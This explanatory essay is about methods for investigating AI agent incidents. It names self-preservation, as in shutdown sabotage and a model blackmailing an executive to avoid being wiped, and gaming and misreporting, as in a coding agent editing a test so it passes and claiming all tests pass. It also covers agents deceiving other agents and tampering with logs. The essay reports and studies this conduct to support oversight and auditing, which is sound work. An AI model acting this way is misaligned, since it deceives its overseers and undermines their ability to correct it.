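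Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, including attempts to submit answers early or save them. The 7 per cent compliance rate therefore doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 per cent of runs. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, which probably explains why Gemini always complied with the advance instruction in Palisade's tests but only 84 per cent of the time in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's.

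With the priority instruction, o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. If an agent never fails in 1,000 runs, its true failure rate in exactly those conditions is probably below 0.3 per cent. But the new wording also told the agent to keep requesting problems, because Gemini had sometimes accepted shutdown by no longer using tools at all. Some of the rise from 84 to 100 per cent may therefore have come from clearer instructions.

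Rajamanoharan and Nanda then tried Palisade's clearer prompts in their own set-up and found that they worked less well than their own prompts. At least part of the disagreement is therefore due to wording. A commenter on Palisade's post eliminated nearly all the resistance by describing the task as a scoring system in which the agent would earn points for shutting down after a warning. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown and codex-mini did so once. However, the commenter also clarified other confusing parts of the task and refined the prompt on two of the models, so the result doesn't show which change mattered.

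Palisade found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite an explicit instruction to allow it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda showed that clearer priorities could remove the resistance, which makes this scenario a poor test for a survival motive. They don't claim that models have no such motive. They added the threat of replacement only to a version where Gemini already complied every time, so a weak preference for survival might not have shown up. A better test would have been to add the threat to the version with 84 per cent compliance and see whether the rate fell.

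In the comments on their analysis, one reader argued that this distinction misses the point, because safety researchers have long predicted that AI systems would resist shutdown if it interfered with almost any goal, including one from the user's prompt. One of the researchers who did the analysis replied that a goal from the prompt is easier to control, because a developer can add an instruction that overrides it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems appear to resist shutdown in some situations, but suggests that most of Palisade's results for twelve other models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

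### Which sentences of the reasoning matter

Investigators can also rerun an agent from the middle of its chain of thought to test whether a particular sentence affected the outcome. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues did this in *Thought Anchors* (2025), using a DeepSeek model and ten hard mathematics problems that it solved in 25 to 75 per cent of attempts. For each sentence in a solution, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence in its place. They then compared the final answers from the two sets, leaving out continuations whose new sentence meant the same as the original.

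Their measure of a sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of outcomes. If *P*(*a*) is the share of runs that reach outcome *a* without the sentence, and *Q*(*a*) is the share with it, then:

importance = sum over all outcomes of *P*(*a*) × log[*P*(*a*) / *Q*(*a*)]

The result is zero if the sentence makes no difference. If it changes the split between two outcomes from 50–50 to 60–40, the result is about 0.02.

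The most important sentences in the reasoning were usually those in which the model made a plan or doubted an earlier step. The older method, which stops the reasoning and demands an answer, makes calculations appear to matter most instead. Bogdan and colleagues point out that an earlier sentence may already have determined the calculation. Once the model has chosen a method, it will probably do the same calculation whichever words come next.

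An investigator should therefore look for the point where the agent settled on its plan, which may be long before it acted. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested how a model judged job applications. It found that the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99 per cent of the time but had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier reasoning had already settled it.

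They also tested stated motives in a blackmail scenario that Anthropic created. A model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and will wipe the model at 5 pm. Some models threaten to reveal the affair and write sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations."

If someone deletes such a sentence, the model may repeat the idea a few lines later, which would hide the effect of the deletion. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. In four models, statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, faster than any other type of sentence. Removing them had almost no effect on the outcome, with importance scores of about 0.001 to 0.003. If two outcomes were equally likely, a score of 0.003 would correspond to a shift of only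 about 4 percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

The stated motive therefore seems to have contributed little to the decision. But the experiment removed only the model's sentences about survival and left the emails about the wipe in the prompt. A model could still have responded to that threat without writing about it. Macar and colleagues call their result suggestive and acknowledge that it covers one scenario and doesn't show what happened inside the models.

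Other parts of the prompt can matter more. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites work by Hopman and colleagues, who removed an instruction to consider what the situation meant for the model's "ability to continue pursuing your goals". The rate of blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 then fell from 86 to 18 per cent. Macar and colleagues' prompt contained the same instruction.

The result also depends on how researchers change the reasoning. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences to discourage blackmail, the model often ignored them or soon returned to its plan. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated in that context worked much better, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Earlier experiments that inserted text the model had not generated may therefore have underestimated how much models depend on their reasoning.

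Sometimes no single sentence in a model's reasoning accounts for its answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model questions with a hint towards a wrong answer and selected chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then put the opening sentences of each chain into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had slightly biased many ordinary steps, so an investigator looking for one false statement might have found nothing.

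A model's internal activity can provide another check. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text as they generate new tokens. Bogdan and colleagues blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured how this changed the model's predictions for later sentences. The results correlated only modestly with those from resampling, averaging 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences close together. This evidence can help show which earlier text the model was using, but collecting it requires access to the model's parameters, and it doesn't directly show a motive.

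### METR's proposal for investigations after incidents

On 28 July 2026, two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs* uses "propensity" to mean what a model will try to do. METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents violate people's intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them thoroughly.

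The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two groups of questions for investigators. The first covers what the agents did and how their reasoning developed, including whether they deceived people or worked together. It also covers whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, which a record of the incident can't establish. The second covers whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address its cause.

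To answer these questions, investigators would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or working copies of the environments, interviews with staff, and the ability to search training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests ablation tests, which apply the same method to the model's training. Researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes.

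An investigation on this scale could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower inquiry first. The August report on the Hugging Face attack was closer to the narrower inquiry, because its terms excluded what the agents would have done in other circumstances. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR is now investigating Anthropic's incidents too.

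### What can make a rerun misleading

The value of a rerun as evidence depends on how closely it reproduces the original situation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends keeping at least the full message history and snapshots of the file system. These may not be enough if the agent used live services. A website may have changed since the incident, a password may have expired, or another agent may no longer be available to reply. Investigators could have a language model imitate the missing services, as the essay suggests, but the agent might then react to a mistake in the imitation.

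The original model may also be unavailable because the company has withdrawn it, as OpenAI did with the main model in the July attack, or replaced it with an update under the same name. The company may have trained the newer version not to repeat the incident, so its good behavior in a rerun is weak evidence about the original.

Even with the right model, an agent may behave differently if it suspects a test. In 89 per cent of the runs where Gemini failed to comply in the version with the advance instruction, it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Rajamanoharan and Nanda compare the situation to an escape room, where a player would assume that a voice warning them not to take a key was part of the game.

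Recognising a test can make a model more or less likely to misbehave. The essay cites work by Lindner and colleagues on Gemini models that recognised a test for a particular kind of misbehaviour and then deliberately misbehaved. Schlatter and colleagues, by contrast, mention an Anthropic finding that models showed more self-preservation when they wrote that they believed a situation was real. Choosing runs in which the model doesn't mention a test helps only a little, because a model may recognise a test without writing about it, as Anthropic acknowledges in its work on simulated deployments.

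### From a tendency to one event

Reruns measure how often an agent does something under given conditions, but an investigator usually wants to explain one act. In the worked example, the agent edited the test in 60 per cent of runs without the note and 48 per cent with it. If these rates are exact and the note had no side effects, how likely is it that the note would have prevented the original edit?

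Of 100 runs without the note, 60 contain an edit to the test. If the note had been there in those same 100 runs, the agent would have edited the test in 48 of them. If all 48 are among the original 60, the note would have prevented 12 of the 60 edits, or 20 per cent. But the note might also have caused edits in some of the 40 runs that had none. At the other extreme, it would have caused edits in all 40, and only 8 of the original 60 runs would still contain one. The note would then have prevented 52 of the 60 edits, or about 87 per cent.

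The chance that the note would have prevented the original edit could therefore be anywhere from 20 to 87 per cent. More runs would give more precise estimates of the two rates, but they wouldn't close this gap, because nobody can observe the same run both with and without the note. If the note never causes an edit, the chance is 20 per cent, but the investigator would need a separate reason to assume that.

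Rerunning the agent works less well for rare acts. If an agent deletes a database once in 10,000 runs, an investigator who reruns it 1,000 times will probably never see a deletion. Restarting the run from a point closer to the act makes the act more likely to recur, but it also fixes more of the earlier reasoning, which may include the cause of the act.

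## How much weight to give each record

When records disagree, no fixed ranking, such as logs first, then messages, then the model's stated reasoning, can settle which to trust, because a record can be the best evidence on one question and worthless on another. In the invented refund example, the payment service's record showed both payments but not which agent sent them. The agent's chain of thought can't establish that any money moved, but if it contains the words "The refund timed out, so I'll send it again", it explains the second payment, which the payment service's record doesn't.

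### Six questions about one action

"Did the agent do it?" can refer to what the model requested, what software executed or what changed as a result. It can also refer to what the agent told others, knew or was trying to achieve. The best evidence for each of these is a different record.

| Question | Best record | Corroboration needed | Commonest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | Stored model output with the tool call | Harness entry for the same call | Reporting a request as a completed action |
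| Executed | Log of the program that ran the call | Returned result with the same identifier | Treating a missing entry as proof that nothing ran |
| Took effect | Effect record | An identifier that ties the effect to this call; the state before and after | Relying on "success" or "timeout" in the harness log |
| Communicated | The channel's stored copy of the message | The sender's tool call; the recipient's stored prompt | Assuming that the recipient read the message |
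| Known | The agent's stored prompt just before it acted | Reasoning or an action that uses the information | Assuming that the agent knew whatever it could have looked up |
| Intended | Full chain of thought, as a source of possible reasons | Reruns that change one condition; facts the model didn't write | Accepting a reason because it sounds plausible |

The harness log and the version history both record that the coding agent requested the edit changing an expected value from 107 to 100, that the edit ran and that the file changed. The message "All tests pass." is in the shared folder. Whether the agent knew that 107 was correct is harder to establish and depends on its prompt. If it had already opened a file that gave the tax rate as 7 per cent, the model had that information available when it made the edit. That doesn't prove the model used it, since a model can overlook a line in a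 long prompt. A later step that applies the 7 per cent rate would be better evidence.

Intention is the only row where the best record is only a starting point, and an intention is only part of a cause. Ezell and colleagues trace incidents to a chain of causes that starts with system factors (such as training and standing instructions), continues with contextual factors (such as the task and the tools), and ends with the agent's own errors. The coding agent may have chosen a shortcut both because its instruction mentioned only the failing test and because its training had rewarded passing tests. The agent's records are unlikely to reveal anything about the training, and even the developer may not know how it contributed. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined badly.

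### Bayes' rule and the edited test

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives a way to calculate how far a piece of evidence should change an opinion. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 75 per cent is the same as odds of 3 to 1, and even odds are 50 per cent. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is under two explanations:

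likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true / probability of the evidence if it is false

The hypothesis is that the coding agent edited the file to game the test and get a passing run, not because it thought the test was out of date. Suppose the investigator starts at even odds, and that an agent with this motive admits it in its chain of thought 25 per cent of the time, while an agent without the motive writes such an admission 1 per cent of the time. These rates are illustrative.

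An admission then has a likelihood ratio of 25 / 1 = 25. This raises the odds from 1:1 to 25:1, a probability of 25/26, or about 96 per cent. If the agent doesn't write the motive, the ratio is 75 / 99, or about 0.76, and the probability falls only from 50 to about 43 per cent.

Counting gives the same result. Among 200 edits, 100 made to game the test and 100 made for other reasons, the investigator would expect 25 true admissions and one false one. The other 174 edits would include 75 made to game the test. The lack of an admission is therefore only weak evidence of innocence, because most agents that game the test don't admit it.

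The next table repeats the calculation with other rates, always from even odds.

| Writes the motive if true | Writes it if false | Ratio for an admission | Probability after an admission | Ratio for silence | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1% | 25 | 96% | 0.76 | 43% |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 99% | 0.10 | 9% |
| 25% | 5% | 5 | 83% | 0.79 | 44% |
| 90% | 5% | 18 | 95% | 0.11 | 10% |

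The weight to give an agent's silence depends almost entirely on how often a guilty agent would confess. If it would confess 90 per cent of the time, silence lowers the probability of guilt from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent, which is close to clearing the agent. The rate of false admissions hardly affects that figure, but it greatly affects the weight of an admission. If a guilty agent would confess 25 per cent of the time, a rise in the false admission rate from 1 to 5 per cent cuts the likelihood ratio for an admission from 25 to 5.

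Acknowledgement rates in the hint experiments described earlier covered almost this whole range, depending on the model and the kind of hint, so an investigator can't apply one published figure to every agent. Researchers have studied false admissions much less.

The starting odds matter as well. If only 5 per cent of such edits are attempts to game a test, the odds start at 1 to 19. An admission with a likelihood ratio of 25 raises them to 25 to 19, or a probability of about 57 per cent. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence, so an investigator who reports it as though it were the probability of guilt will overstate the case.

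In the example, the agent gave an innocent reason for its edit when it wrote that the expected value "looks out of date". The table counts this as "silence", together with edits made without any reason. Suppose that agents gaming a test write an innocent reason 30 per cent of the time and no reason 45 per cent of the time, while other agents do so 60 and 39 per cent of the time. An innocent reason then has a ratio of 0.5, which lowers the probability of gaming from 50 to 33 per cent. Giving no reason has a ratio of about 1.15, which raises the probability slightly, to 54 per cent. With different assumptions, an innocent reason could be no evidence either way, for example if training had taught the model to write one before every edit.

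### Several accounts from one model

The coding agent gave its innocent reason twice, in its chain of thought and in its reply to the developer the next day. If it had also given that reason in its message to the publishing agent, there would be three accounts. An investigator who gave each one a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and multiplied them would get 0.125, and the probability that the agent gamed the test would fall to 11 per cent.

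That calculation is wrong because it treats three texts from one model as three witnesses who never spoke to each other. Each new account should count only for what it adds to the earlier ones:

combined ratio = ratio for A × ratio for B, given A × ratio for C, given A and B

If the model's prompt still contains the sentence about the outdated value, the model will probably repeat it when someone asks, whatever its motive was. If it does so 95 per cent of the time in either case, the ratio is 95 / 95 = 1, so the repetition adds no evidence and the probability stays at 33 per cent.

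The mistake is just as serious with admissions. If two admissions each have a likelihood ratio of 25 and are independent, their combined ratio is 625, which gives a probability of 99.8 per cent from even odds. If the later admission only repeats the earlier one, the probability stays at 96 per cent, the same as with one admission.

A model's accounts of its work are not independent of each other, even if the earlier ones are removed from its prompt so that it can't copy them. If the model misread a file at the start of the run, the error can appear in its reasoning, its messages and its final report. Training can also affect all three in the same way, for instance by rewarding text that makes the work look successful. Two agents that run on the same model share these tendencies, so one agent's favourable opinion of the other is weaker evidence than an outsider's.

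A fact that the model didn't write usually deserves more weight than another account. The investigator could look up the tax rate in the shop's written specification, which predates the run. Suppose the test is correct in 90 per cent of cases where an agent is gaming it, and in 30 per cent of cases where the agent honestly thinks it is out of date. If the specification shows that the test was correct, the ratio for that finding is 3. Multiplying is reasonable this time because the agent's wording had no influence on the specification. The combined ratio is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, or a 60 per cent probability that the agent was gaming the test, so the finding more than cancels the effect of the agent's explanation.

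Contradictions between an agent's accounts can also be informative because they give the investigator a specific conflict to resolve. For example, an agent might write "I can't find the bug" before editing a test and "I corrected an outdated test" afterwards.

### When the records disagree

Suppose an agent writes "I'll put the original test back", but the log contains no such edit. The investigator should normally rely on the log for what happened and treat the sentence as a plan. The investigator should then find out whether the agent dropped the plan, the harness blocked the call, or the log has a gap. The version history would show whether the file changed.

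Conversely, the log may show an edit that is missing from the agent's stated reasoning. The reasoning may be incomplete, or a background script or another agent with the same password may have made the edit. The investigator should therefore trace the edit to the process that made it before attributing it to the agent.

The log no longer deserves this preference if an agent's reasoning describes tampering with it, as some agents' reasoning did in the July 2026 attack. An investigator can't use a falsified log to refute such a statement, and has to compare the statement with a record the agent couldn't change. Even one false entry lowers the value of other entries with the same protection, which is why Nian and colleagues treat integrity as the foundation of their other four audit conditions.

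In the archive example, a planning agent told a third agent, "The export is done. Delete the old records." If the planning agent's chain of thought just before that message contained the words "The export failed", the two texts would be strong evidence that it passed on something it had reason to think false. They would not establish whether the export had failed. An investigator would need to check the archive's own records for that.

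Before calling the message deceptive, the investigator should check for other explanations. A second export may have succeeded between the two texts, the message may refer to a different export, or an earlier script may have posted it automatically. If none of these explanations holds, it is reasonable to conclude that the agent misled the other agent. Its motive would still be uncertain, because an agent might write the sentence to hide a failure or just to get to the end of a checklist.

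An agent may report that it reviewed all twelve files in a project when the log shows that it opened nine. If the log is known to cover every way of reading a file, a false report is the more likely explanation, since agents often overstate their work. That coverage needs checking because one command can print several files at once, and a helper agent with its own log may have read the other three.

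Even if the report is false, the agent may not have known that. The harness may have shortened the conversation and removed the list of files that remained. The stored prompt for the final step would show whether the agent still had the information it needed to report correctly.

In the refund example, all three records can be checked against an effect record, the payment service's, which contains two payments of £40. The harness logged a timeout for the agent's first request. The agent then wrote in its chain of thought that the refund had failed, and after a second attempt it told another agent that the customer had received £40.

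The harness log, the agent's reasoning and its message all conflict with the payment service's record, but they count as one source because the agent's only information about the first request was the timeout that the harness returned. The payment service was closer to the event, so the best inference is that the money moved twice and that the agent didn't know. To confirm this, the investigator should match the request identifiers, check for a later reversal and, if possible, look at the customer's bank statement.

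An effect record can also be wrong, for example if it belongs to a test account with a similar name. The effect record is better evidence of the payments, but the three records that were wrong about the payments are still the best evidence of why the agent sent the second request.

### What financial auditors do

Financial auditors have long had to decide how far to trust records produced by the companies they audit. In the United States, auditors of listed companies follow standards from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, requires evidence to be both relevant and reliable. A record can therefore be reliable and still not support a particular conclusion. For example, a reliable action log doesn't establish an AI system's motive.

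The standard roughly ranks evidence by reliability, though only "in general". Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is better than evidence obtained through someone else, and an original document is better than a copy. Information from the company is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it.

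Much of this also applies to agents. The payment service's record comes from an independent source, and a summary of a chain of thought is worse than a copy because it leaves things out. An explanation from the agent resembles what auditors call inquiry. The PCAOB tells auditors to ask knowledgeable people questions, but says that answers from company staff alone aren't enough to support a conclusion about whether a control works. It also says that more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality, which is a good rule for an investigator who has five explanations from one model.

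Auditors can also check whether recorded transactions really happened by starting from the company's books and looking for the events, but to check whether the books are complete, they need to start from the events and look for the entries. An investigator who checks every refund in the harness log against the payment service will never discover a refund that the harness didn't log, but will find it by checking the payment service's list against the log. The outside researchers in the Hugging Face case also started from the events when they took messages from the board and searched for the transcripts that had produced them.

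Under another rule in the standard, an auditor who picks items because they look suspicious can't project the results to the whole population. Suppose a company searches a million agent runs for the word "cheat", reads the 200 that match and finds cheating in 150. The 75 per cent rate applies only to those 200 runs, and the company still doesn't know how many of its agents cheat.

A newer paragraph covers electronic information that the company received from outside and passed to the auditor. The auditor has to understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, and either test whether the company modified it or test the company's controls. This applies to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). By the same reasoning, a payment record that the agent's operator exported to a spreadsheet is weaker evidence than one that the investigator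 gets from the payment service.

If two sources are inconsistent, the auditor must resolve the inconsistency and consider its effect on the rest of the audit. If a third party attaches restrictions or disclaimers to its evidence, the auditor should assess how they affect its reliability. An investigator working from redacted transcripts could reasonably assess the redactions in the same way.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) is revising the international counterpart, ISA 500. It released its *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised)* (2026) in August, with comments due by 15 December. The IAASB says the draft updates the definition of audit evidence for a digital environment and strengthens the requirements for evaluating relevance and reliability. The board's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) targets the last quarter of 2027 for a final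 version.

The comparison has limits, because an accountant can ask a finance director about a payment and hold that person to the answer later, while an agent's answer may come from an instance that had no part in the event.

### Statements and machine output in court

American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof that its content is true. If an employee emails a colleague, "All tests pass," a party can use the email to show that the colleague received those words, but needs an exception to the hearsay rule to use it as proof that the tests passed. This closely resembles the distinction between the sending of an agent's message, which is an event, and the claim the message makes.

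The rule applies to statements by people, however, and a model isn't a person. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) explains why the federal committee he chairs doubts that the hearsay rule fits AI output. The remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The committee thinks the problem is closer to that of expert evidence, which must meet the reliability requirements of Federal Rule of Evidence 702. Rule 702 already applies if an expert witness relies on an AI tool, but it may not apply if a party submits the output directly or through a witness who only ran the tool.

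The committee drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap. AI output that would count as expert evidence if a person gave it would have to meet the same requirements as that evidence. It would have to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. Under the committee's 2026 revision, the party offering the output would ordinarily need an expert to explain the system, but in exceptional circumstances other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough. The party would also have to notify the other side.

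The draft would probably treat different kinds of agent records differently. A language model's statement that 97 of 100 agents had a particular motive resembles an expert's opinion, because a person could normally give that evidence only as an expert, while a log entry with a time and a command does not. An agent's explanation of its own action is harder to classify. Under the draft's explanatory note, courts would consider which records a system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. If nobody can explain how a system reached a result, the court should usually find that the party relying on it hasn't shown the method to be reliable, unless evidence such as validation studies shows a low error rate.

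The note also distinguishes authenticity from reliability. Under an existing rule, a certificate can establish that a computer record is genuine, but the other side can still argue that the information in it is wrong. Digital signatures and hash chains also can't establish that the information in a record is correct.

Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the advisory committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department opposed, and the public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026. The original text covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of simple instruments such as thermometers. Trial lawyers objected that this could cover location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. Law professor Andrea Roth suggested "computer-generated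 conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The Justice Department argued in a letter that existing rules were enough.

On 7 May 2026 the advisory committee decided not to advance the rule, and in June the committee above it also took no action. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. At a meeting with outside experts on 15 October, panellists had trouble separating AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported on 3 November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

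Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, proposes to extend the definition of hearsay to AI statements instead. He argues, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), that no current rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. His change wouldn't exclude all AI statements, because the existing hearsay exceptions would still apply. It would suit agent records in one respect, since a court would have to ask what a party wants to prove with a statement. But the committee's objection about cross-examination remains, and questioning a copy of the model is only a partial substitute.

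The committee has a separate working draft, Rule 901(c), for evidence that generative AI may have fabricated. A party alleging fabrication would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The other party would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The draft's definition includes text, so it might cover a tool-call record that an agent had altered. Furman reports that the committee sees no need for the amendment yet because few courts have faced the problem. In a survey of 931 judges, 15 reported a deepfake challenge.

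### False precision

Every number in the edited-test calculation was invented, so critics can fairly object that a figure such as "43 per cent" makes a guess look like a measurement. Even measured rates would come from experiments on other tasks and sometimes on older models.

The objection is a good reason to leave the final number out of an audit report unless the investigator can defend each rate behind it, but a weaker reason to skip the calculation. Starting from even odds, the four pairs of rates in the earlier table give a probability of 83 to 99 per cent that the agent gamed the test after an admission, and 9 to 44 per cent after silence. So after an admission, the investigator would think the agent had probably gamed the test, whichever pair is right. Silence could almost clear the agent or barely change the investigator's view, depending on the pair.

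The starting odds need the same treatment. If they are 1 to 9, an admission puts the probability of test-gaming between 36 and 91 per cent, and the conclusion is no longer safe. The investigator's next task is then to learn how common test-gaming is with this agent.

An investigator can measure some of the missing rates by giving the same model coding tasks that are impossible to pass honestly and counting how often it writes that it is gaming the test. This rate would be better than one from another model, although the model may behave differently when a task is obviously impossible. To measure false admissions, the investigator would need tasks with tests that really are out of date.

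A conclusion stated without numbers is still uncertain. An investigator who writes "The silence strongly suggests that the agent acted in good faith" is assuming a high admission rate without stating it, so readers can't challenge the assumption. An investigator who can't defend even a broad range for that rate should report that the question is open.

### Wording for an audit report

A report should let its readers see which findings come straight from a record, which ones the investigator inferred and which questions remain open. For the edited test, it could use wording like this:

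| Status | Wording |
|---|---|
| Recorded action | "The harness log records that the coding agent changed the expected value from 107 to 100. The version history contains the same change." |
| Recorded statement | "Before the edit, the model wrote: 'The expected value looks out of date, so I will correct it.' We treat this as a record of what it wrote, not as proof of its reason." |
| Inferred | "We infer that the publishing agent released the program because of the message 'All tests pass.' Its prompt contained the message, and its instructions required passing tests. We have not rerun it without the message." |
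| Unknown | "We do not know whether the coding agent took the test to be out of date. Only the model's own statements support that reason." |

The inferred finding includes its grounds and a check that could overturn it. If the investigator later reruns the publishing agent without the message and the agent still releases the program, readers can see which finding has to change.

An investigator's choice of verb can imply more than the record shows. "The agent admitted", "the agent realised" and "the agent lied" each contain a finding about knowledge or intention, and are easy to use by accident in a passage meant to cover only events. "The model wrote" is safer until the investigator has argued for such a finding. Likewise, "the agent sent the request" shouldn't become "the agent refunded the customer" unless the payment service's record supports it.

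A report that lists a motive as "unknown" should say why, because the remedy depends on the reason. If the developer has the full chain of thought but supplied only a summary, the investigator can ask for the original. If the developer has deleted it, a rerun may be the only option. If the complete records fit two motives equally well, the report should name both.

The phrase "there is no evidence that" is especially ambiguous because it can describe a thorough search or no search at all. For the shop's refund, a report could say, "The log records every approval, and it contains none for this refund." If the log has no field for approvals, the report should say, "The log does not record approvals, so we cannot tell whether anyone approved this refund."
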